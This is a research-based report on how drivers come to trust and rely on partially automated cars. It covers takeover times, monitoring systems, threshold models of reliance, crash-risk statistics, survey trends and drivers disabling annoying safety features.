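Other studies give averages of under three seconds, mainly because they stop timing at a different moment. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, measures the time to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The average on that measure is 2.72 seconds, although averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within a study, most drivers respond quickly and a few take much longer, so a car designed for the average driver would leave those few without enough time.

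A driver who has just taken back the controls may not yet understand the traffic. In a German experiment, *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, 90% of heavily distracted drivers had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within six to seven seconds. They needed 12 to 15 seconds before they had also glanced at the mirror and the speedometer, which the researchers took as a sign that they knew what was going on around them. Drivers in the Iowa simulator took the controls in under five seconds but needed another 15 to 25 seconds before they drove and looked around normally.

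A car at 65 mph covers 95 feet (29 metres) every second. The distances below assume that the car doesn't slow down.

| Time | What the driver has done by then | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | Made a first deliberate input (average across studies) | 260 feet (79 m) |
| 5 to 8 seconds | Regained control safely (Virginia Tech) | 480 to 760 feet (145 to 232 m) |
| 12 to 15 seconds | Checked mirror and speedometer (German experiment) | 1,140 to 1,430 feet (349 to 436 m) |
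| 17 seconds | Taken control (slowest cases in the NHTSA study) | 1,620 feet (494 m) |

Many of these experiments measure time from the moment the car signals the driver to take over. A Level 2 car may give no signal, so the driver has to notice the hazard first, and the measured times don't include that step.

Many drivers still notice hazards while the car steers and brakes for itself. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and examined 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. Where the takeover involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases, so these drivers were evidently watching the road. But the takeover data leave out hazards the driver never saw, so they can't show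 how often drivers miss one.

Taking over did not immediately end the danger either. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the cars came within fewer seconds of a collision in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, this margin was smallest an average of about 1.2 seconds after they took over.

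### What people believe these systems can do

A driver who thinks the car can drive itself has no reason to watch the road. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. In it, 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

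These drivers used their systems routinely, and many said the car had at some point done something unexpected that forced them to take over suddenly. Some were doing something they shouldn't have been at the time. The drivers who had seen their system fail kept using it, which is tolerance in the strict sense. Even with regular use, not all of the drivers had learned their system's limits.

The gap between 53% and 12% has several possible causes. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. Its owners were mostly men over 50, while ProPILOT Assist's owners were about evenly split between men and women. Someone who wants a self-driving car may also choose the system that seems closest to one, in which case they believed the car could drive itself before they bought it.

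Product names alone can mislead people who have never used the systems. AAA's January 2023 survey found that 22% of Americans expected systems with names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. The survey had 949 qualifying respondents and a margin of error of 4.3 points, so the true share is probably between 18% and 26%. Nearly one in ten drivers believed they could already buy a car that would drive while they slept. Most drivers in the survey were also afraid of fully self-driving cars, so the public can fear the technology in general and still overtrust the versions on sale.

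A 2019 IIHS survey compared the names of driver-assistance systems. Hands-free driving seemed safe to 27% of respondents with Super Cruise, 33% with ProPILOT Assist, and a higher share with Autopilot, according to InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot*. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the competing systems. Super Cruise had the lowest share for hands-free driving even though it was the one designed for it, so respondents can't have been judging by what the systems could do. Among owners the order changed, and Super Cruise users were the most relaxed. Using the car, or seeing its advertising, probably affects trust more than the name does.

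### Can the car keep its driver attentive?

Cars can monitor drivers and remind them to pay attention. This worked in a narrow sense for the Tesla drivers, who answered the reminders faster and let far fewer escalate. But they also spent more time looking away and doing other things around each reminder. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that drivers will just nudge the wheel if a car trains them to think that this is what paying attention means.

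The Volvo results are similar. The second software update made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent, with a red icon and pulsing tones. Drivers in group C, who had this version, kept both hands off the wheel for about four seconds on average with Pilot Assist on before putting one back, compared with 11 seconds for group A in its second fortnight. Yet group C was the most distracted of the three groups. The sensor measures only steering, so a driver can avoid the warnings by keeping one hand on the wheel while holding a phone in the other.

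Cameras that follow the driver's head or eyes come closer to measuring attention. In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems. Its standard requires a visible and an audible warning within ten seconds of the driver losing focus, and either a third kind of alert or an emergency slowdown within 20 seconds. Lexus's Teammate, two Ford systems and Super Cruise met these requirements, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. When a test driver looked away and held a foam block in both hands, Teammate gave its alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. At 65 mph, a car travels about 380 feet in four seconds.

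The ratings show that a car can detect when a driver stares away from the road. They don't show that owners pay more attention after months of driving with the camera, and some may learn to glance up every few seconds, much as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. A camera also can't detect daydreaming, since, as Mueller and colleagues point out, no system on the market can tell what a driver is thinking. Monitoring may also reassure people too much. Most of the owners who had received reminders told IIHS that the alerts made them feel safer using the technology, and users of Super Cruise, which monitors the driver's face, were the most willing to treat their car as self-driving.

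Another approach is to give the driver more to do. Ford's and Nissan's lane centring stays on when the driver adjusts the steering, while Tesla's and General Motors' stops. In a survey of 1,260 owners for IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, those with the shared-steering systems were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would go hands-free in risky situations. This is weaker evidence than a field trial that randomly assigned drivers to one design or the other, because owners were only saying what they would do, and Ford buyers may differ from Tesla buyers in other ways.

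Drivers seem to resent being watched less than carmakers might fear. *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, an IIHS survey of more than 1,000 people, found that they preferred systems with safeguards. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* reports that most owners find the reminders helpful, though some find them annoying and try to get round them.

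## Why can trust rise abruptly when a system improves gradually?

A car's software can improve gradually while its owner goes straight from never using it to using it on every trip. Switching the system on is a yes-or-no decision, so a slight improvement is enough to persuade an owner who was already close to using it. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulated dairies and juice factories, which psychologists used to study trust in machines long before cars could steer themselves.

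### Trust compared with self-confidence

In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant, which heats a liquid enough to kill germs. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the design. The plant had two pumps and a heater, each of which people could leave on automatic or control by hand. Each person ran the plant 60 times over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every run. On runs 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

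In their own experiment, Yang and colleagues also found that wrong advice from software lowered people's trust in it by more than right advice raised it. They showed 75 adults a series of pictures and later asked them to pick those pictures out, with advice from software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 40 choices.

Trust ratings therefore tend to rise slowly and fall quickly, which is almost the opposite of the abrupt rise claimed for self-driving cars. Reliance is more likely than rated trust to rise abruptly.

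Reliance on automation depends on people's confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the machine. For the 1992 thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee also asked operators how confident they were in running the plant by hand. Trust and self-confidence, together with each person's general leaning for or against automation, explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. Operators tended to hand over control when they trusted the machine more than themselves, and otherwise to keep it.

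The same comparison seems to apply in cars. In a study of an early navigation aid, the aid's mistakes reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew, where they were more confident of finding their own way, than in one they didn't. Drivers are usually confident in their driving too. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) notes that most people rate their driving as above average. But that confidence can drop within an hour. A driver who is tired or stuck in a dull queue may switch on a system they ignored that morning, even though it hasn't improved.

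### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed this research and sorted the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose.

Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. A driver who notices that the car held its lane all the way home is judging performance. Process is how the machine works and whether that method suits the situation. A driver who knows the car finds its lane by following the painted lines has a reason to trust it less where the paint has worn away. Purpose is what the designers built the machine for. A driver who knows a system is designed for motorways has a reason to leave it off in town.

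Drivers spend hours observing a system's performance. They learn much less about its process, because that happens in software, and many learn about its purpose mainly from the product's name and advertising. Lee and See report that trust tends to be fragile when it rests on only one of these grounds. They also describe how people infer what they don't know. Someone who has watched a machine perform well will usually assume that it works in a sensible way, even if they have no idea how.

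*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two more pasteurizer experiments, which suggest that operators' trust depends mainly on how competent the automation seems to them. Operators used the automation they trusted and otherwise worked by hand. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it didn't affect how well the plant ran.

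Muir and Moray also found that trust started with faith, a general belief that the machine would cope, and only later came to depend on experience of it, but this result has not held up well. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with 12 students and then put drivers in a simulator with partial automation. In both settings, the best predictor of trust from the start onwards was dependability, roughly the judgement that a machine can be counted on. That judgement is about the machine as a whole, so it extends to situations the person has never seen it handle.

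### Why lanes and braking might matter most

These results suggest why lane keeping and braking have a special role. The car does both throughout a drive, passengers can see and feel them, and anyone who drives knows what doing them well looks like. Recognising a lorry lying on its side at night matters far more for the passenger's survival, but almost no passenger will ever find out whether the car can do it. The visible-competence hypothesis is that people judge the skills they can see and assume the hidden ones are about as good.

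This is a sensible assumption about human drivers. Someone who holds a lane well and brakes smoothly is probably awake, sober and able to see, so they will probably notice an overturned lorry too. The assumption is less reliable for a car, because a system can follow painted lines perfectly and still fail to recognise an unusual obstacle. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how well a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. A driver with low functional specificity trusts the car as a whole, so its good performance on the motorway also leads them to trust it at junctions and roadworks.

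A direct test would give people rides in cars that differ in smoothness but not in crash risk, tell them the crash figures, and see whether their trust depends more on the smoothness or the figures. Muir and Moray's pasteurizer studies partly resemble this test. Operators lost trust over a flaw that did no harm, so they were reacting to how the machine looked rather than to its results. Their distrust also spread from one function of a pump to another, though not to separate equipment. If drivers think of the car as one machine, trust might spread in the same way from steering to hazard detection. But the experiments showed the spread of distrust, and trust may not spread as easily.

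Yang and colleagues also found that good advice raised trust more when the person had got the answer wrong on their own, which counts somewhat against the hypothesis. Most drivers can keep to a lane without help, so each mile of good lane-keeping should add only a little trust, while one timely stop for a car the driver hadn't noticed should add a lot. Lane-keeping could still add the most trust in total because there are so many miles of it. Jieun Lee's simulator drivers also seem to have cared more about whether a failure was dangerous than about its type, which suggests that people don't judge a system only by how smoothly it drives.

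People can lose trust in a machine while it improves if they cannot see the improvement. In an experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues briefly showed people patterns of blue and orange squares and asked which colour there was more of, with software recommending an answer. For 53 participants, the software's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% over 300 patterns, but their trust fell. According to Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation*, a summary by the research team, these users never regained any trust, even when the software had become perfect. In a follow-up, trust did rise in a group whose software started at 70% accuracy.

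One explanation is that a bad first impression lasts. Another is that the participants couldn't tell that the software was improving. The colours were split 51 to 49, the pattern was on screen for 1.2 seconds, and nobody told the participants whether an answer was right. A driver knows immediately whether the car is in its lane. If the second explanation is right, people would come to trust an improving car as long as it improved at something they could see.

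### What a thousand smooth miles can show

It is easy to calculate how little a driver's own experience reveals about the risk of death. Suppose a car has the same small probability p of failing in each mile. The probability of n miles in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

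(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per mile. After 1,000 such miles, the bound is about 3 failures per 1,000 miles, or one every 333 miles.

A driver's own experience is useful for judging common faults. If a car wandered out of its lane once every 50 miles on average, the chance of it staying in its lane for 1,000 miles would be about two in a billion, so a driver who has seen it do so can safely conclude that it wanders less often than that. Braking in traffic is just as easy to check. A commuter whose car stops behind others 40 times a day sees 200 stops in a working week, and if all go well, the failure rate is probably below 1.5% per stop.

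Fatal crashes are far too rare to show quickly whether self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. American drivers have 1.09 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about one every 92 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe, self-driving cars would have to drive about three times that distance, or 275 million miles, without a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, published this figure and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

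| Distance without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | one per 333 miles |
| 13,500 miles (about a year of driving) | one per 4,500 miles |
| 810,000 miles (60 years of driving) | one per 270,000 miles |
| 275 million miles | one per 92 million miles |

Even a lifetime of perfect trips can't show that a self-driving car is anywhere near as safe as a human driver. For example, a thousand miles without a death rule out only death rates more than 275,000 times the human rate.

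Driving 1,000 miles without a fatal crash should barely change a driver's mind about how safe their car is. A driver might start out thinking it equally likely that the car is as safe as a human driver and that it is 100 times as deadly. The safe car would complete 1,000 miles without a fatal crash 99.999% of the time, and the deadly one 99.89% of the time. After 1,000 such miles, the driver should raise the probability that the car is the safe one from 50% to 50.03%.

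In practice, the evidence is even weaker. The formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but drivers mostly use these systems on easy roads. It also assumes that the car stays the same, but a software update may change the risk in either direction.

Some engineers expected the public to demand extreme safety. In 2020 the robotics blog Caches to Caches quoted a prediction that society would accept machine drivers only if they cut deaths from one per million hours of driving to one per billion. Confirming the lower rate would take three billion hours of driving without a death. Caches to Caches considered the prediction already disproved by the wide use of Tesla's Autopilot. But Autopilot leaves the driver in charge, so its wide use doesn't disprove a prediction about replacing drivers. Still, the owners who came to rely on Autopilot can't have learned its risk of a fatal crash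 from their own trips.

They must have relied on something else, but the arithmetic doesn't show that it was the car's lane keeping and braking. They could also have trusted the brand, a friend's opinion or the company's published statistics.

### How a threshold turns a gradual change into a sudden one

In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) built a mathematical model of the comparison between trust and self-confidence. They tested it on data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant in four-minute trials. During some of the trials, faults in either the automatic or the manual control grew steadily worse. People could divide each trial between the two controls, but nearly everyone used just one for the whole trial.

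In the model, trust T after each time step n is a mixture of previous trust and current belief B about how capable the automation is:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + random noise.

The number s sets the inertia. At s = 0.5, the value Gao and Lee used, half of the gap between trust and belief closes at each step. Self-confidence follows the same rule, using the person's belief about their own ability. The person's preference P is trust minus self-confidence. They switch to automatic control when P rises above a threshold θ, switch back to manual when P falls below −θ, and otherwise stay in the current mode.

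If a driver's self-confidence is 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is 0.27, the value Gao and Lee settled on, the driver starts using the system once trust passes 0.87. If trust starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.05 with each software update, the driver doesn't use the system after any of the first seven updates, then switches to full use after the eighth. They then keep using it until trust falls below 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.87, whether they use the system depends on whether they were already using it. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it could explain why people who are used to a system tolerate mistakes that would have kept them from starting.

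The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in the juice plant data, and its fit depended mostly on the threshold. In the condition where Gao and Lee varied the settings one at a time, the fit dropped from 79% to 6% without a threshold, but only to 77% without inertia in trust. The small effect of inertia makes sense, because inertia only delays a change. However, Gao and Lee chose the settings to fit these same data, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the model would predict a new experiment.

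Drivers may not be as all-or-nothing as the juice plant operators, who may not have found it worth switching twice in a four-minute trial. In most of the trials that tested reliance, the equipment was also getting worse, whereas the claim about cars concerns improvement. Lee and See caution that reliance often comes in degrees. For example, a driver can switch on lane centring and keep watching the road, then begin to glance away for one second, and later for three.

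How suddenly a person's trust changes also depends on what they can observe. With many machines, people learn how good the automation is only by using it. Gao and Lee's simulations suggest that someone who has gone back to manual control can therefore miss the machine's recovery for a long time. For example, a driver who tried lane centring in 2021, disliked it and switched it off has seen none of the improvements since. If they try it again in a new rental car, their trust may jump because they see five years of gradual progress in one afternoon.

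Trust can also reinforce itself. Muir and Moray's operators watched the automation less when they trusted it more, as did some of Google's commuters in 2012, despite having promised to keep watching. Someone who looks away half the time will miss about half of the car's small wobbles. The car then seems twice as steady, which is a reason to watch it even less. Lee and See point out that a loop like this can magnify small differences between people. If two drivers start with nearly the same level of trust, one might try the system and come to trust it more, while the other never tries it.

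How abruptly trust rises across a whole population depends on how much people's thresholds differ. Suppose that perceived competence runs from 0 to 100 and that each person relies on the system once it passes their own threshold. Suppose also that the thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 70. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of the spread.

| Perceived competence | Share relying on the system if thresholds have a standard deviation of 5 | Share if it is 20 |
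|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 31% |
| 65 | 16% | 40% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 75 | 84% | 60% |
| 80 | 98% | 69% |

An improvement from 65 to 75 raises the share of users from 16% to 84% if people are alike, but only from 40% to 60% if they differ widely. Each person changes abruptly in both cases.

The pace of improvement also matters. If perceived competence rises by two points a year, the share of users grows by at most 16 points a year with the narrow spread and 4 points with the wide one. Any decent survey would detect a 16-point rise, but AAA's survey could not distinguish a 4-point rise from chance, because that takes a yearly change of about six points.

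Nobody has measured how much people's thresholds for trusting self-driving cars vary. They probably vary widely, given how much drivers in the same field studies differed in how long they took to relax, and how much people in the same country disagree about riding in a driverless car. If so, gradual improvement should change public opinion gradually.

### Telling a step from a steep curve

A sudden step and a steep but smooth rise look the same in averages over two weeks and several drivers, like those in the Volvo study. To distinguish them, researchers would need hourly or finer logs from each car, aligned on the day each driver's behavior changed rather than the day each driver got the car.

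The way researchers ask about trust can also make gradual changes look abrupt. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) discusses earlier experiments in which people seemed to revise their estimates of a probability in jumps. Some of those jumps may have occurred because leaving an answer alone took less effort than changing it. The paper uses data that largely avoid this problem. Participants classified ships with automated advice, and after each ship they moved a slider to show how likely they thought the advice was to be right next time. The slider went back to 50% every time, so repeating an answer took effort too.

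With estimates from 240 people, the team compared several models of learning. In one, which they call "if it ain't broke", a person keeps the same estimate until the evidence against it becomes too strong, and then changes it all at once. The model that did best overall is more gradual. In it, a person keeps two running estimates and corrects both after every ship:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate),

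where the outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. One estimate has a low learning rate and the other a high one. The person goes by the slow estimate unless it has been badly wrong, and then uses the fast one.

Suppose both estimates start at 60% and the advice is right three times in a row. The slow estimate, with a learning rate of 0.05, rises to 62%, 64% and 66%, while the fast one, with a rate of 0.5, rises to 80%, 90% and 95%. Someone who then switched from the slow estimate to the fast one would seem to jump 29 points, although both estimates had risen smoothly. The participants also differed considerably in how they learned, so a model that fits best overall may be wrong for many of them. These were beliefs about reliability, and reliance could change abruptly even while those beliefs changed smoothly.

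The most telling experiment for reliance would improve a system in small increments and then degrade it by the same increments. If reliance follows a steep curve, it should be the same at a given level of quality in both directions. If there is a true step with hysteresis, people should start using the system at one level and stop only at a clearly lower one. Researchers could test this in a driving simulator by varying how well the car holds its lane. If they kept the rate of dangerous failures constant and told participants what it was, the experiment would also test the visible-competence hypothesis. They would have to hold each level long enough for people to settle, because inertia also makes reliance lag behind quality.

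Trust can jump suddenly across the whole public only if people influence one another. Lee and See list reputation and gossip among the influences on trust, so suppose a system seems more competent the more people use it. In the threshold model above, a sudden jump is then possible only if going from no users to universal use raises perceived competence by more than about 2.5 standard deviations. That is 12.5 points if the standard deviation is 5, and 50 points, half the scale, if it is 20.

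If thresholds have a standard deviation of 5 and social influence can add 20 points to perceived competence, the share of users rises gradually to 17% as the car improves, then jumps to 99% when the competence people would perceive if nobody else used the car reaches about 62. If the car then got worse, nearly everyone would keep using it until that figure fell to about 58, and then nearly everyone would stop. To find such a tipping point in practice, researchers would have to follow places where the same car is on sale but different numbers of people use it. Where social influence is strong enough, otherwise similar towns should end up with either very few users or very many, and seldom a number in between.

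## Do people accept driver assistance more readily than driverless cars?

American drivers trust driver assistance more than driverless cars. The gap has widened since 2019, as support for assistance has slowly grown and support for driverless cars has fallen somewhat. This fits poorly with the idea that people first get used to lane centring and then accept driverless cars.

### Opinion by level of automation, 2019–2025

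The best evidence comes from the AAA Foundation's yearly survey. Zhang and colleagues analysed answers from roughly 1,800 to 2,200 licensed drivers a year, all members of an online panel recruited through random phone numbers and addresses. Everyone first watched a video explaining the levels of automation, and the researchers kept only those who then said they understood at least some of it. These drivers are probably better informed than the public, but they are also less likely to confuse Autopilot with a driverless taxi.

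One question asked which level drivers would be most comfortable owning within the next couple of years if cost were no barrier. Level 2's share ranged from 20% to 26% across the seven surveys, and Level 3's from 23% to 24%. Only Level 2 had a statistically significant trend, which was upward. The researchers plotted the yearly figures without printing them, but Level 2's share can't have risen by more than six points between any two surveys, less than half of the 13-point jump in fear that AAA measured in 2023. Chance alone can produce a difference of about 2.6 points between two simple random samples of 2,000 people, and somewhat more after weighting.

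Drivers also said how much they would trust a car at each level to avoid a crash. Trust in Level 2 rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. The fall was significant among men, and graduates showed a similar pattern, even though both groups are generally keener than average on high automation.

Drivers were also less worried about Level 2. The table shows the share who were very or extremely concerned about each problem in 2025.

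| Concern | Level 2 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 47.2% | 80.6% |
| Price | 46.8% | 71.7% |
| Data privacy | 39.6% | 61.4% |
| Hacking | 36.0% | 68.1% |

Every concern about Level 2 has eased since 2019, but most concerns about the higher levels have not. The gap in concern about hacking is 32 points, almost as large as the 33-point gap for malfunction. People can't tell whether a car could be hacked by watching it keep to its lane, so better driving would not ease that concern. Nearly half of drivers were still seriously concerned that a Level 2 car might malfunction, even as Level 2 grew more popular, so some of them presumably wanted one despite that concern.

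The survey's decline in comfort with driverless taxis may not reflect drivers' views of Waymo's taxis, because the question described Level 5 vehicles, which could drive anywhere at any time. No such taxi exists yet. Comfort with Level 5 private cars, rental cars and buses also fell, but comfort with Level 5 trains rose, so drivers hadn't turned against all computer-controlled transport.

F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that 78% of drivers in AAA's separate survey for 2025 wanted carmakers to put safety systems ahead of self-driving features. The share who wanted the reverse was 13%, down from 18% in 2022. Most drivers said they would definitely or probably want automatic emergency braking (64%) and lane-keeping assistance (59%) in their next car.

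Many people want driver assistance but fear driverless cars. River Cities' Reader's *New AAA survey reveals that Americans still leery of a driverless future* reported that in AAA's early 2017 survey, 59% of drivers wanted driver assistance technology in their next car and 78% were afraid to ride in a self-driving one. Those shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of drivers must have held both views.

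### Do owners trust assistance because they have used it?

AAA has long argued that people trust automated technology more once they have experience with it. In AAA's *Three-Quarters of Americans "Afraid" to Ride in a Self-Driving Vehicle* (2016), drivers whose cars had semi-automated features were on average 75% more likely to trust those features than drivers without them. This is a relative difference, and the gap in percentage points is much smaller. Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) gives the figures for three of the features.

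| Feature | Owners who trust it | Non-owners who trust it | Owners more likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure warning or lane keeping | 84% | 50% | 68% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 73% | 47% | 55% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 71% | 44% | 61% |

A later AAA comparison put the average at about 68%, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, so the gap itself seems real.

The cause of the gap in trust between owners and non-owners is less clear, because people who already trust a feature are more likely to buy it. Suppose that 550 of every 1,000 drivers trust lane keeping before they have ever used it. If 22% of them buy a car with the feature and only 5% of the other 450 do, then 84% of owners will trust it, compared with 50% of non-owners. The example produces the same 84% and 50% that AAA reported without anyone changing their mind.

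AAA's results suggest that this sorting happens. Among drivers who did not want the features on their next car, 84% said they trusted their own driving more than the technology, and 57% did not want to pay extra. Buyers in 2016 were therefore probably richer and less sure of their own driving than other drivers, as well as more trusting of the technology. Some may also have come to like the features because they had paid for them. Sorting probably matters less today, since many cars now include lane centring as standard. A better test would be to survey the same people before they got the car and again a year later, or to compare owners of the last model without a feature with owners of the first model that had it as standard.

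Even if using driver assistance builds trust in it, that trust may not extend to driverless cars. AAA officials have argued both ways. In its 2016 release, AAA called the features "building blocks" and suggested that gradual experience could ease fear of self-driving cars. A year later, its engineering director, Greg Brannon, told Consumer Reports that drivers may find the assistance then available too inconsistent to replace a human, "and they're correct". On his account, people whose cars often lose the lane markings in rain have a good reason to avoid driverless taxis. AAA (2019) again reported that exposure to assistance improves comfort, although fear of self-driving cars had barely changed.

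### Assistance that annoys people

Drivers sometimes switch off assistance features they paid for. IIHS has sent staff to car dealerships to check which features are switched on in cars brought in for service. This measures behaviour, so it is better evidence of tolerance than a questionnaire.

IIHS reported that in an early study of Hondas, only a third of the cars had lane-departure warning switched on, while all but one had forward collision warning on. The same cars had both features, so a general dislike of technology can't explain the difference. A lane-departure warning can sound whenever the driver drifts over a line without signalling, which happens several times a trip on some roads. A collision warning usually sounds far less often and for a more obvious reason.

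Carmakers then changed the lane systems so that fewer beeped and more vibrated or gently steered the car back. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reports that a 2024 check of nearly 2,400 vehicles in the Washington area found lane systems on in 87% of them, up from 51% eight years earlier. The share with front crash prevention on barely changed over the same period, from 93% to 94%, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Study*.

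The 36-point rise is larger than any change in the opinion surveys. Two studies eight years apart can't show whether it was sudden, and both the cars and the drivers differed between them. But design is a more likely cause than a general growth in acceptance of automation. In the earlier study, the share of lane systems left on ranged from 21% to 77% depending on the carmaker, according to Wakeman (2025). That 56-point range is wider than the rise between the studies. In both studies, drivers were more likely to switch off systems with an audible alert, according to Kelley Blue Book.

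Checking whether drivers leave these systems on can be misleading, because some systems switch themselves back on whenever the car starts, which would make any owner appear to tolerate them. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, dealt with this by counting only systems that remember their last setting. Even so, a driver may never have noticed a system that is on, so a high proportion of systems left on is better evidence that people put up with a feature than that they trust it.

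The seat-belt interlock of 1974 is a more extreme case. From 15 August 1973, NHTSA required new 1974-model cars to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until front-seat occupants had pulled out or fastened their belts. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that earlier cars only gave a reminder, which people had defeated by knotting the belt or leaving it fastened behind them. The interlock was meant to prevent those workarounds.

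The seat-belt interlock worked as intended, but people hated it. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety science, told Slotkin, in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, that it felt "intrusive, patronizing, and prone to annoying glitches". A heavy bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. On 27 October 1974, just over 14 months after the rule took effect, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or accepting them as a way to meet its standards. The same law limited seat-belt buzzers to eight seconds (U.S. Code, 2009). Three weeks later, Senator Thomas Eagleton asked NHTSA about disconnecting the devices already in people's cars, and the agency replied that it had no rules on the matter.

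Congress dropped the limit on seat belt buzzers in 2012, but *49 U.S.C. § 30124* still bars regulators from requiring a seat belt interlock. Drivers might now tolerate a milder version. In a later IIHS study, described in The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, about 80% of participants found it acceptable for a car not to shift into gear until they buckled up, but only 32% favoured an ignition interlock.

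The interlock is an imperfect comparison, because it forced people to do something and many of them disliked the belt itself, whereas lane centring is meant to relieve drivers of a chore. But interlocks and lane warnings are both evidence that visible competence isn't enough to win tolerance, since they could work as designed and still lead people to disable them. Someone may switch off a beeping lane warning without doubting its accuracy.

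### Level 3 and the wish to take over

Level 3 automation falls between driver assistance and a driverless car, because the car drives but the human must take over when the car requests it. If experience with driver assistance makes people more willing to accept further automation, the effect should appear first at Level 3.

*Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026) tested this with survey answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries, including China, India, Brazil, the United States and Britain. The drivers read a description of a Level 3 car and rated statements about it, including one about whether they intended to use such a car. They also said which of nine assistance features they had used. The average number used was 1.8, and the median was one.

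The analysis estimated how strongly each factor was associated with the intention to use a Level 3 car, with the other factors held constant. Each coefficient below is the change in intention, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation rise in that factor.

| Factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Expecting the car to be useful | 0.382 |
| Thinking that people important to them would approve | 0.331 |
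| Expecting to enjoy it | 0.185 |
| Expecting it to be easy to use | 0.054 |
| Number of assistance features used | 0.028 |

The coefficient for experience is tiny, at 0.028. One standard deviation of experience is about 2.5 features, so going from none of the nine features to all of them is an increase of 3.6 standard deviations. That increase is associated with a rise in intention of 3.6 × 0.028, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

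This is weaker evidence than it seems that experience doesn't carry over. Using lane centring might persuade someone that a Level 3 car would be useful, and that effect would then be attributed to usefulness rather than experience. The answers about usefulness were also almost indistinguishable from the answers about intention, scoring 0.966 on a measure of overlap where 1 means that two scales capture the same thing. Holding usefulness constant therefore comes close to holding intention constant, which leaves little for experience to explain. The count of features tried also treats ten minutes with a parking aid the same as five years with adaptive cruise control. The study does show that people with the same opinion of Level 3 cars are about equally keen to use one, however many features they have tried.

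Level 3 has not become more popular in the United States. Its share in the AAA Foundation's survey stayed at 23% to 24%, even though it would give drivers more free time than Level 2 and still have a human ready to take over.

People want to be able to take over from the automation. In the AAA (2020) survey, 72% of Americans said they would feel safer in a self-driving car if they could take control when something went wrong. Fewer said they would feel safer knowing that the car had passed rigorous tests (47%) or after seeing or experiencing a demonstration (42%). Similarly, IIHS found that more drivers preferred hands-on versions of Level 2 features than hands-free ones, and that drivers overwhelmingly wanted to trigger lane changes themselves.

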